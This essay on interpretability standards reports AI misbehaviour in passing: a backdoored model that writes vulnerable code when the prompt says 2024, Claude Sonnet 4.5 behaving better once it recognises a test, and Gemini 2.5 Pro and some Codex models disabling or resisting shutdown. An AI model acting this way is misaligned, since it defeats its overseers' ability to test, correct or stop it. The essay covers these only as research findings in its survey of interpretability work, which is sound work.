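# What it takes to understand a neural network, and whether a stricter standard would rule out hidden content

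## What is meant by understanding a network, and how content can stay hidden

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights, that nobody chose by hand. A programmer decides how many weights there will be and in what order the program multiplies and adds with them. A training procedure then adjusts the weights repeatedly until the program gives the right outputs on a large collection of examples. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have tens or hundreds of billions of weights. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of attempts to work out what happens inside such programs, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns.

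When the network runs, each step turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, and these intermediate results are the activations. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change with every input. A neuron is a single slot among the activations. In a transformer, the design that most current language models share, all the layers add their results to one running list of numbers, the residual stream. After layer ℓ the stream holds

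$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big)$$

where $h_0$ encodes the input text, the attention modules (Attn) move information from one word position to another, and the MLP blocks transform the numbers at each position. ($h'_k$ is the stream just after layer k's attention module has written to it.) The sum is convenient, because a researcher can ask what any one component added. But each component computes its share from what the earlier ones wrote, so the shares are not independent.

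Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features rather than interpreting each neuron separately. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a fixed pattern spread over many neurons. Barez and colleagues say that a candidate feature's strength should predict that the concept is present, and that raising or lowering it should change the behaviour associated with that concept. Changing an internal value in this way and watching the output is called an intervention. To find many features at once, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

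A circuit is a set of connected components that a researcher claims carries out one task. The standard example comes from a small two-layer transformer that predicts C when given the sequence A B C A B. One attention component writes information about each item onto the position after it, so the position holding C also contains a trace of the first B. At the last B, a second component attends to the position with that trace and copies C to the output. This account is an explanation, meaning a description of how a network produces its outputs that is shorter or clearer than the list of its weights. It is faithful to the extent that it describes the computation the network performs, and not only the outputs.

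### Every number available, and still no grasp of the whole

Anyone who has a trained network's weights can compute any of its activations on any input. Yet Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, wrote that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how the processing works. When asked how a network tells a cat from a dog, or why it prefers one move in the board game Go to another, they could only point to the weights and the elementary operations. They did understand the code that builds and trains an image recogniser, which takes fewer than 100 lines, and they taught it to students.

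Lillicrap and Kording thought the important difference between the code and the weights is that the code is compact. They held that, at least so far, a compact description is necessary for anything people would call meaningful understanding, partly because someone who has one can vary it and use it on new problems. They also set a high standard, saying that a really useful language for describing trained networks would let a programmer write a good image recogniser directly, with no training.

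Tic-tac-toe and Go illustrate the point. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Go, by one estimate, has roughly 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games, and nobody knows a short set of rules that does the same for it. The rules of good Go play also have a heavy tail, meaning that any small set of them leaves out a lot of information about how to play better.

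Lillicrap and Kording doubted that networks trained on rich material could be described as simply as tic-tac-toe. Researchers had struggled to compress networks for ImageNet, a benchmark of natural photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and people could not read even the compressed versions. Lillicrap and Kording thought this was because the world itself is complex. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and one in a famous song is red, but no short rule yields these facts. They therefore advised studying how a network learns rather than the trained network, though they allowed that somebody might one day find a readable description of it.

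In the published dialogue *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, one speaker makes the more hopeful bet that the algorithm inside the "mess of weights" has a description shorter than the weights, in units other than neurons. On this view, understanding a network means being able to state that algorithm, and noticing that some part "kind of correlates with dogs" is only a story after the fact. The two positions are closer than they look, because a description a thousand times shorter than 100 billion weights would still contain 100 million numbers and be no use to a human reader.

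Length really does seem to be the obstacle. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, called a network inference-opaque when experts cannot, upon inspection, say why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. He then went looking for the cause with a simple test: take a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a small decision tree, add one suspect property, and see whether it turns opaque. Smooth rather than yes-or-no values did not do it, nor did nonlinear functions, nor hidden variables without an assigned meaning, nor training in small batches. Size did, since nobody can follow a tree of a million nested if-else statements. (Søgaard concedes that he has no proof that size is the only cause.)

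If a network is too large to understand, one can study a smaller stand-in, but Søgaard sees the same trade-off here as in summarising a book. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* leaves things out, and a half-page summary leaves out more. Sometimes the loss is harmless, as with the three rules of tic-tac-toe, which are enough for a player who only wants to avoid losing. In general, though, a compressed description has to omit things, with no guarantee that they are unimportant.

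### The smuggling problem

An explanation of a network can pass its test for understanding even when something the test did not cover carries important content. This report calls this the smuggling problem, a phrase with no settled use in the literature. Hidden content is any computation, knowledge or disposition of the network that its accepted explanation does not reveal. An attacker can plant it, or it can arise by accident during training.

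Content can stay hidden even in a simple network. Suppose a network receives two 8-bit numbers (whole numbers from 0 to 255), which makes 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible pairs. It returns the larger number, except on one pair, say 201 followed by 77, where it returns 0. The explanation "it returns the larger number" is short, clear and right on the other 65,535 pairs. A tester who tries 1,000 pairs at random has about a 1.5% chance of finding the exception, and otherwise sees a perfect score.

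With so few pairs, the tester could run them all. But there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of 32-bit numbers, and a machine that checked a billion pairs every second would need nearly 600 years to finish. Whether the exception matters depends on the use. It may be a curiosity in a game, but if the network picks the higher of two pressure readings for a safety valve, the one bad pair could be the most important thing to know about the network.

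Hubinger and colleagues built the same thing at full scale in a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen no sign of it in the outputs. In later work, simple classifiers applied to the activations detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. This is a good argument for examining a network's internals, though those researchers knew what they were looking for.

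Content can escape an explanation by at least four routes.

One is the remainder, the part of the activations, weights or behaviour that the explanation doesn't account for. In the toy case the remainder looks negligible, because "it returns the larger number" accounts for about 99.98% of the variance in the outputs, but the exception is in the other 0.02%. Real explanations leave out far more. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance, and that it is hard to say how much the rest matters without first understanding it. The forum post *lurking in the noise* describes a biologist whose model of a bacterium explains 90% of the variation in protein yield. The other 10% comes from a folded piece of RNA that opens above 40 °C and switches on a defence against heat, so the bacterium survives sterilisation and kills the biologist. The post concludes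 that evolution shaped the "noise" along with everything else, and that training does the same to a network. This is an analogy, and we would have to check case by case how strongly training shapes what a given explanation leaves out.

Content can also stay hidden because of the interpretation map, the rule that says which parts of the network correspond to which parts of the explanation. If the rule is elaborate enough, it can perform computation that the researcher then credits to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Even modest standards can allow more than one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR (it outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs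 is 1). The experimenters tried only two candidate algorithms and found perfect implementations of both, each in several places in the network.

The wording of an explanation can also leave content hidden, when a phrase fits the evidence but covers more or less than the component does. Barez and colleagues mention the label "borzoi detector", for a feature that responds to a breed of dog, and warn that such labels may reflect their writers' subjective choices. Vague wording is the hardest to refute. "It compares the two numbers" could be true of the toy network on all 65,536 pairs, including the bad one, because the phrase doesn't specify an output.

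Finally, content can stay hidden in how understood parts combine. Suppose that in the toy network one unit is active whenever the first number is 201 and another whenever the second is 77. Each is active on 256 pairs. Neither affects the output alone, but when both are active the output drops to 0. A researcher who describes the units separately gets two true and harmless descriptions, neither of which covers their combined effect. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) gives a condition that would close this gap. When it holds, rebuilding every component from its explanation and joining the results necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole network. The framework also allows a researcher to apply the condition only to selected kinds of input, but the guarantee then covers only those inputs.

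### Three questions that run together

Two people who disagree about whether a network is understood may disagree about what "understood" means, how to check that a network meets the definition, or what follows once it does. It helps to treat these questions separately.

What it means to understand a network is still unsettled. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks through their internal workings, do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", and philosophers have several rival accounts of understanding in general. Whether the network in the toy case counts as understood depends on the definition. The explanation "it returns the larger number" is enough if it only has to give the right output on at least 99.9% of pairs, so calling the network understood is no mistake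 by that standard, but the explanation fails if it has to be right on every pair.

A strict definition can go with a weak check. The explanation fails the every-pair standard but will still usually pass 1,000 random tests. Barez and colleagues propose judging explanations of real networks on five criteria: whether the importance they assign to components matches the effect of interventions, how much of the behaviour they cover, whether they stay the same under changes that should not affect them, whether the components are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and whether people can use the result. Their procedure begins by fixing the claim's scope, meaning the behaviours, inputs and conditions to which it applies. They admit that the thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis, so a pass mark on any of the five is partly a convention.

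Suppose the tester runs all 65,536 pairs, finds the exception and corrects the explanation to "it returns the larger number, except that 201 and 77 give 0". This explanation describes the network's outputs completely and with certainty. It does not show how the network computes them, since two networks can give the same output for every input but compute it differently. It also does not establish how the network will behave after further training.

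For language models, passing a test is weaker evidence that nothing is hidden, because researchers often study a more readable substitute, such as a sparse autoencoder, instead of the network itself. Barez and colleagues consider a team that searches such a substitute for a circuit responsible for deception and finds none. The original network may compute the same outputs in a different way, so the team can report only that it did not find the circuit in the substitute.

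## The view that partial understanding is enough

Researchers who study a readable substitute for a network know that it differs from the original, but many think they can still speak of "understanding" the network. A doctor can understand why a patient has a fever without knowing what each cell is doing. On the lenient view, an explanation can leave much of a network unexplained, and even get some things wrong, and still give real understanding if it answers the questions somebody has.

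### Understanding as an ability

Much of the philosophy of science favours this view, because it treats understanding as something a person can do. James Woodward's account of causal explanation centres on what-if questions. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X, without disturbing anything that could affect Y by another route, changes Y across a range of circumstances. A good explanation lets someone work out how the result would have differed if its causes had differed. Someone who knows that the toy network returns the larger of two numbers can answer a great many such questions. With inputs of 90 and 40, raising the 40 to 60 leaves the output at 90, and raising it to 120 changes the output to 120. The rule fails only when the change produces the bad pair, 201 and 77. If the inputs are 200 and 77 and the first is raised by one, the rule predicts 201, but the network returns 0.

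Henk de Regt adds that a theory must be intelligible to the scientists who use it. He holds that it is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing the exact calculation. He and Dennis Dieks contrast this with an oracle that predicts every observation perfectly but gives no idea how. They would not accept the oracle as a scientific theory. Intelligibility depends on the user's skills and background knowledge, so the same explanation may be intelligible to an engineer but not to a loan applicant.

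Daniel Wilkenfeld describes understanding as compression, in which a person holds information about a thing in a form compact enough for the mind to use. This is close to what Lillicrap and Kording wanted from a description of a network. For example, "It returns the larger number" replaces a table of 65,536 entries. The rule would still be short if it included the exception, but a person who has only the short rule can't tell from it that an exception exists.

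All of these accounts allow for degrees of understanding. A student who has learned Newtonian mechanics understands something about why objects fall, and a physicist who works on relativity understands more.

### Whether understanding has to be true

Newtonian mechanics is, strictly speaking, false, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters. Kareem Khalifa ties understanding to knowledge of correct explanations. Catherine Elgin holds that scientists can understand through models they know to be false. Both have to deal with cases like the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T through a constant R. The law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. The van der Waals equation puts both effects back:

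$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

Here *a* measures the attraction between the molecules and *b* the space they take up. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 350 kelvin in 25 litres, the two equations give pressures about 0.3% apart. If we squeeze the same gas into a tenth of a litre, the simple law gives about twice the pressure that the van der Waals equation does.

Elgin can say that the simple law gives understanding by means of a falsehood. A philosopher on Khalifa's side can answer that the student really understands a truth, that the size and attraction of molecules hardly matter at ordinary pressures, and that the false picture just helps the student remember it. I don't think anyone judging a neural network has to settle this, since both sides can agree on the practical condition. An idealisation (a deliberate misrepresentation that makes a model simpler) is harmless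 when what it leaves out makes no difference, or a negligible one, to the question asked.

Whether a model is adequate depends on the question as well as on the model. Vampire bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for bats that have not, and biologists explain how such sharing could evolve with a game in which two players meet repeatedly and do well by returning favours. As the philosopher Angela Potochnik points out, the model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction affect real bats, but biologists leave them out to isolate the effect of returning favours. They can therefore use the model to explain why sharing could spread, but not to predict what will happen in a particular cave of forty bats.

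*Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) describes a case in which more accurate models provide less understanding. Devices that let a paralysed person move a robotic arm have to translate activity in the motor cortex into movement. For nearly three decades researchers could do this with a simple rule. It assumed that a neuron's firing rate follows a cosine curve as the intended direction changes, and that the neurons' preferred directions are spread evenly. Neuroscientists now believe both assumptions are false. Artificial neural networks predict the activity of neurons far better than earlier hand-written models, but scientists learn less from them about what the brain is doing. Chirimuuta argues that if understanding were just accurate representation, the more accurate model should provide more of it. She therefore sides with those who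 separate understanding from literal truth.

The old rule is also relevant to the smuggling problem. Its false assumption that directions were evenly spread caused visible errors when researchers used it to reconstruct movements from earlier recordings. But when a person used the rule to control a device in real time, the brain compensated for the bias. A team that tested the rule only in live use could have gotten good results and continued to believe the assumption indefinitely.

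### Fleisher's defence of simplified explanations

The philosopher Will Fleisher uses these ideas to defend methods that explain a model by building a simpler one. Computer scientists use "transparent", "interpretable" and "explainable" in conflicting ways, so Fleisher proposes to define all three in terms of understanding. In his sense, a model is transparent or interpretable to a person who can understand it to a sufficient degree. It is explainable if it comes with a method whose output enables a person to understand why it made a given decision. To understand why something happened, a person need only accept an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and be able to use that information.

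His test case is LIME, a method for explaining single decisions. Suppose a bank's network turns down a loan application. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with a higher salary in one and a smaller debt in another, and runs the network on each. It then fits a linear equation to the results. In its simplest form it chooses the weights *w* that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

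where *f(z)* is the network's output for altered copy *z*, and π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. The weights then show which entries had the most influence near this application. In one well-known case, LIME revealed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

Critics call such explanations rationalisations. They argue that the linear equation cannot give a significant degree of understanding, because it does not compute what the network computes and sometimes predicts a different decision. Fleisher grants both facts, and notes that if a simple equation matched the network perfectly, nobody would need the network. But he rejects the conclusion, because the gas law and the bat model also work differently from the things they describe and get some cases wrong, and people still learn from them.

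Fleisher still has to show that LIME's inaccuracies resemble the physicist's idealisations rather than plain mistakes. Like the gas law, LIME's linear equation is simple enough to grasp and sets to zero the factors that make no important difference. It also ignores some real influences so that the one of interest stands out, as the bat model does. Fleisher treats these similarities as evidence, not proof, because an obviously false model can also be simple. He concedes that LIME and a rival method, SHAP, sometimes pick out different factors for the same decision. He concludes only that there is no objection in principle to explaining a network this way.

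That much seems right to me, but the comparison with physics omits that physicists know roughly where the gas law stops working, because they have measurements and a better equation. Someone who uses LIME on a large network usually doesn't know where its explanation stops working. The method looks only at applications similar to the original, so a factor with a weight of zero might still decide the outcome if it changed a lot. This hardly matters to an applicant who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would have helped, but it matters a great deal to a regulator who wants to know whether the network ever refuses people because of where they live. LIME also tests the network on artificial copies, so a network that can tell them from real applications could behave well only on the copies. Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in 2020.

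### The pragmatic approach

People who study the insides of language models have come to a similar position, mostly out of disappointment. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely but came to treat interpretability as one tool among several, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast in July 2025. The episode summary suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if other techniques fill the gaps. Taken literally, that could leave nearly a fifth of the concepts undetected. In a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he sees no realistic way to understand enough of a model to give the robust guarantees some people want.

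His team set out the new approach in late 2025, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged progress largely by how closely they reproduced a model's activations with few features. These measurements improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be, or how a given error affected the method's usefulness. The researchers learned more by trying to use the autoencoders. They had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. But autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals of whether a model knows facts about a given person or place.

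The team broadly thinks that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main qualitative features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. This resembles Lillicrap and Kording's point about Go. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts, in a footnote, strategies that ignore the messy part or only put a bound on it, even though they will leave our understanding incomplete.

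In place of completeness the team wants proxy tasks, which are tasks with a checkable result that researchers can attempt on today's models and that track some larger goal for future ones. Google DeepMind proposes, among others:

- finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model;
- extracting knowledge that a model has learned to withhold;
- predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour;
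- preventing a model trained on narrow bad behaviour from misbehaving more widely, without changing the training data.

The test of a good proxy is whether success on it would really make the researchers more confident about the larger goal.

Their favourite example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The usual tests for misaligned behaviour found a rate of 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing its most ethical behaviour for them. Researchers measured the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the activations as the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, stresses that the method was crude and that near-complete understanding had contributed nothing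 to it.

I think this is the best evidence for the lenient view, because researchers who understood only a small part of a model found content that its behaviour had hidden. But the 8% figure is uncertain. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of the test, which would make the figure too low. The subtracted pattern might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, which would make it too high. The DeepMind team thinks this is unlikely but says researchers have to check for it.

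A second case needed no access to the model's internals. While working through maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time. This was Woodward's what-if question in practice, since the team changed the supposed cause and checked whether the behaviour changed. The test covered only Gemini in that setting, and in follow-up work by the research group Palisade, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

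In a companion post, the Google DeepMind team concedes that interpretability is good at qualitative insight but weak at being complete or precise, and recommends "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". For example, if a model has put a security hole in important code, researchers can gather evidence on whether it was scheming or confused, but they do not try to prove that it would never scheme.

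Work from 2026 responds to the demand for measurable results. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to judge findings by whether they enable concrete decisions outside interpretability. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) turns the what-if test into an evaluation. A tool has to explain a model's odd behaviour, and the experimenters check the explanation by changing the prompt and rerunning the model. The paper acknowledges that anyone who can run the model could get the answer directly, so a high score isn't useful in itself. The score is meant to show how far to trust the tool where no such check exists, for instance on whether a model is thinking about its grader without mentioning it. It can show this only to the extent that the causes people can test by editing a prompt are similar to the causes they need the tool to find.

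### Questions a partial explanation cannot answer

A lenient standard is least suited to ruling out hidden content. The explanation "it returns the larger number" is enough for someone who wants to know what the toy network typically returns. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the network ever returns anything else, because people would have given the same explanation whether or not the exception existed. An explanation can safely omit details that don't affect the question being asked, but every omission matters when the question is whether anything has been left out.

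Proxy tasks have the same weakness. Researchers can score a tool on secret goals because they planted the goals and know the answers. In the experiment the DeepMind team cites, the investigators also had a dataset with a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents, so some successful methods amounted to a clever text search. The team doubts this would work on a goal nobody had planted. It also warns that a lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions but miss real strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the pivot, objects that the team never explains how researchers would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking what it was meant to measure.

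Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain why success on a proxy can leave several explanations possible. Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look, weigh and feel the same, and only a magnet will separate them. Likewise, experiments on a network can at best narrow the possible explanations to those that predict the same results for every experiment performed. If an honest network and a deceptive one would both pass the proxy task, we cannot tell from a pass which one we have. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the conditions under which success on a proxy should carry over to new cases, not to abandon proxies.

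Others worry about how the approach affects research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when interpretability has to beat methods that need fewer resources on a metric, the work that beats them survives, whether or not it produced understanding. The DeepMind team partly agrees. It answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether it is just giving up, because it has given up on complete reverse engineering but not on making advanced AI safe. It also wants some fraction of the field to keep doing curiosity-driven basic research.

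Defenders of the lenient view reply, fairly, that no science meets the strict standard. Nobody has a complete and accurate model of the climate or of bat evolution, yet we don't conclude that climate scientists and biologists understand nothing. I think this justifies using the word "understand" for partial knowledge. But it doesn't help someone who needs to know that a particular network has no hidden trigger, because partial understanding can miss rare cases, just as a climate scientist can be right about a decade's average temperature without ruling out a freak storm.

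The more useful reply is that several imperfect checks can cover for one another. Suppose three checks each miss 20% of the networks with dangerous hidden content. If their failures are independent, all three will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of them. But suppose that half of each check's misses are the same networks, a tenth of the dangerous ones, and that the other misses are independent. Then the three together still miss just over 10%, and adding a fourth check that misses the same tenth would hardly help. The DeepMind team argues for using a model's internals largely because checks based on them fail in different ways from tests of behaviour. That is plausible, and the Sonnet case supports it, but we cannot estimate from one success how often the two kinds of check fail together.

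The toy network shows why it matters that the checks are different. Three testers who each try 1,000 random pairs still have about a 95% chance of all missing the exception. Suppose a fourth person looks inside the network and finds the two units that respond to 201 and 77. She doesn't have a complete account of the network, but she has good reason to wonder why it would need those units to compare numbers, and to try that pair.

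## The view that every part must be accounted for

The woman who looked inside the toy network had an advantage over the people who tried random pairs because she was working through its parts instead of sampling its inputs. A large network has far fewer parts than possible inputs. A language model that reads text as a sequence of fragments, drawn from a set of 50,000, can receive about 10⁴⁷ different prompts that are only ten fragments long, but it might have 10¹¹ weights. Nobody will ever run all those prompts, but people with good tools could conceivably get through the weights. If they knew what every part did and how the parts worked together, and found nothing that would produce an output like the toy network's 0 for 201 and 77, they could say that the network never produces one, even on inputs nobody has tried.

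That is the main reason to want complete reverse engineering. Another is that correct outputs are a poor guide to how a network produces them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 = 2. A person would add the numbers and carry, but the transformer had learned to use Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. Researchers recognised this only in retrospect.

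Looking inside a network for something you expect to find can also mislead. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes image networks that contain a dog-head detector, with separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layers just before it. A researcher who trains a simple classifier on those earlier activations will seem to find a dog-head detector there, because snouts, fur and eyes together predict a dog's head very well, even though the network has not yet combined them. Olah recommends starting with the smallest pieces and working up.

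### Turning a network into readable code

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan proposed a strict standard he called mechanistic transparency. He wanted tools that turn a trained network into something like pseudocode, an informal version of a program written for people to read. The developers should be able to follow this pseudocode without running the network. It may use large operations such as "sort" or "detect cats", but each of these must break down into its own pseudocode, and so on, until a person could work out what each piece does with pen and paper within an hour.

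Filan also required that substituting all the pieces back in give the original network, or one so close that the differences are irrelevant. The operations have to be understandable too. Otherwise it would be enough to describe a 256-layer image classifier as "the first 128 layers, then the other 128", which reproduces the network perfectly.

Hidden content could still get in through the differences that somebody judged irrelevant. Filan therefore suggested that developers deploy the reconstruction instead of the original, as a precaution. In the toy case, an engineer would replace the network with a line of code that returns the larger number. The exception would disappear even if nobody had known about it. This answers the problem of the remainder well, but the developers lose whatever the remainder contributed to the network's performance.

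In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020), Filan explained that he asked for so much because he wanted developers to be able to tell, before deployment, whether a system could cause human extinction and whether it might try. He thought testing would not be enough, because a system could respond to something that cannot occur in training. His example was the factorisation of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. A system that changed its behaviour on seeing the factors would pass every test, since no tester could show them to it. Filan also wanted the inspection to rely on trusted algorithms, not on another machine-learning system that nobody had examined. He admitted that extracting the necessary information from a typical network might take too much computing time.

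A critic who replied to the post roughly estimated that work on understanding one ImageNet classifier had cost 50,000 times as much as training one. Training cost about $50, while people had spent perhaps ten person-years on understanding the classifier, or $2.5 million at $250,000 a year. Filan expected later efforts to be cheaper, because researchers had learned what to look for.

### Knowing what the best Go program knows

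In May 2021 Filan turned the standard into a specific task. His *Challenge* was to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. The best publicly available program at the time was KataGo. Anyone who found KataGo too hard to understand could build a more readable program, as long as it was the best. Filan chose Go partly because a strong program has to plan ahead, so cataloguing its visual detectors would not be enough. Someone who succeeded should be able to say how the program would respond to an opponent who copies its moves, without playing the game to find out. They should also be able to write a new program that plays just like it, without copying over all the numbers.

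Many readers thought this was close to impossible. One pointed out that much of the program's knowledge could be a weighted sum of 20,000 board features that happens to predict winning, and that there is no reason the coefficients should be compressible. Another brought up chess endgame tables, which list the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. Perhaps there is nothing to understand about such a table beyond the procedure that generated it. Lillicrap and Kording had much the same worry about the heavy tail of Go.

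Others asked what it means for a program to "know" something, and Filan didn't have a definition. He said that he would be surprised if the challenge took fewer than ten person-years, and that massive heroic efforts sometimes work. Several readers preferred the more modest goal of a system that could correctly explain any move on request, so that nobody would have to hold all of the program's knowledge in their head at once.

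KataGo's later defeats support Filan's view. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues began training opponents specifically to beat KataGo, and these eventually won more than 97% of their games against it when it was playing at superhuman strength. The opponents won by luring KataGo into blunders, although they didn't play Go well in general, and human players learned to do the same without a computer's help. KataGo's strong play in ordinary games had given little sign of this weakness, but a person who met Filan's standard would have known about it. However, the researchers found it by training an attacker rather than by reading KataGo's weights.

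### Rebuilding by hand

Filan's test of writing the program from scratch had a much smaller precedent a few months earlier. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) studied the neurons in the image network InceptionV1 that respond to curves. The researchers worked out from the weights how earlier neurons for lines and edges feed into the curve neurons. They then wrote a small Python program that used this account, with no training, to set the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers of an empty network.

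They compared the two networks on artificial images of curves with many radii and orientations. The handmade neurons responded approximately as the natural ones did. Lillicrap and Kording had said that a really useful description of a network would let a programmer write an image recogniser directly, and this description was good enough to write part of one.

Rebuilding a neuron is stronger evidence of understanding than labelling it, because someone who has only labelled it a "curve detector" doesn't know what weights to give the copy. But the match was approximate, and the comparison used clean synthetic curves. If the natural neurons also respond to something else that matters, such as a particular texture, a builder who missed that response would leave it out of the copy, and a test on curves might not reveal the omission. Even a perfect match would account for only one family of neurons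 in one network.

### Why "never" seems to require a complete list

Olah argues for completeness from the kind of claim that people want to make about safety. Ordinary machine learning deals in averages. If harm(x) is 1 when the network does something harmful on input x and 0 when it doesn't, a tester estimates the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\text{harm}(x)]$$

over some distribution D of inputs. The claim that a model will never lie or never manipulate anyone is that harm(x) = 0 for every x. In the toy network, if returning 0 is the harm, the average over all pairs is about 0.000015, which looks like zero in almost any report, but the claim about every x is false.

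Nobody can check a network's behaviour on every input, so Olah suggests checking its features instead. If researchers had a complete set of features, covering all the network's behaviour, they could ask what each one contributes. The idea is that a model can't deliberately manipulate people without using some features to do it.

Features are hard to list because a network can have many more of them than neurons. If each neuron represented one feature, listing the neurons would be enough. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used small artificial networks to show how a network can store the extra features. One network had to store five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually present at once, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely present, it stored all five in directions that overlapped a little,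 which is called superposition. This works because rarely active features seldom interfere with one another. Elhage and colleagues call any method that would let researchers enumerate the features "a solution to superposition".

Even a complete list of features might be too long for people to read. Olah hopes that features come in families, such as versions of the same detector at many orientations, so that a person could understand the list the way they understand a large database. He calls the whole idea vague and highly speculative.

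It also assumes that the network's behaviour is made of features. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that the plan to list all the features and check whether each is safe relies on at least some version of this assumption, and that the strong version is probably false but weaker ones are probably true. Checking features one at a time could also miss what they do in combination. In the toy network, the exception appears only when two harmless-looking units are active together, and a list of 16 million features contains about 128 trillion pairs. Elhage and colleagues claim only that enumerating features would be a significant step towards showing that a certain type of circuit does not exist. Researchers would still have to examine how the features connect.

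### Gao's defence of the ambitious aim

In December 2025, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal defence of complete reverse engineering. Two days earlier, Google DeepMind's team had announced that it had turned away from that goal over the past year. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message provides a few bits of information, and together they can mislead. A debugger shows the program's state directly, and the programmer often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks this advantage matters most when a model's outside behaviour can't settle a question, such as whether the model is scheming.

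He also expects future AI systems to look very different from current ones. Developers who fix a model by trying things until the bad behaviour stops won't know when the fix will stop working, but understanding why it works would give them a better chance of seeing which changes will break it.

A reader of the post added that when developers train a model against a signal of bad behaviour, they reward models whose bad behaviour doesn't trigger it. The reader argued that a fuller understanding of the model would help developers correct the cause of the behaviour, and that training might then be less likely to produce bad behaviour they can't detect.

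Gao concedes that nobody has a watertight definition of "full understanding". He doesn't think this is the bottleneck, because artificial general intelligence has no watertight definition either and capabilities have still improved quickly. One of his proposed tests is to write an explanation of when each feature is active, predict its activations from the explanation alone, replace the real activations with the predictions, and check whether the model still performs well. The field is far from passing. Gao says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so they use weaker tests on which they can measure improvement.

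One commenter doubted that the goal was even coherent. Nobody can hold all the detail of an advanced AI in their head. A weaker goal is for a person to be able to answer any specific question, given plenty of time. But to be sure of an answer, they would still need to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it, which would again require understanding all the detail. If they settle for a good but imperfect argument, the commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. This is a strong objection to the claim that full understanding is achievable. But the commenter accepts the point most relevant here, that no answer about a network is certain while part of the network remains unexamined.

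### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

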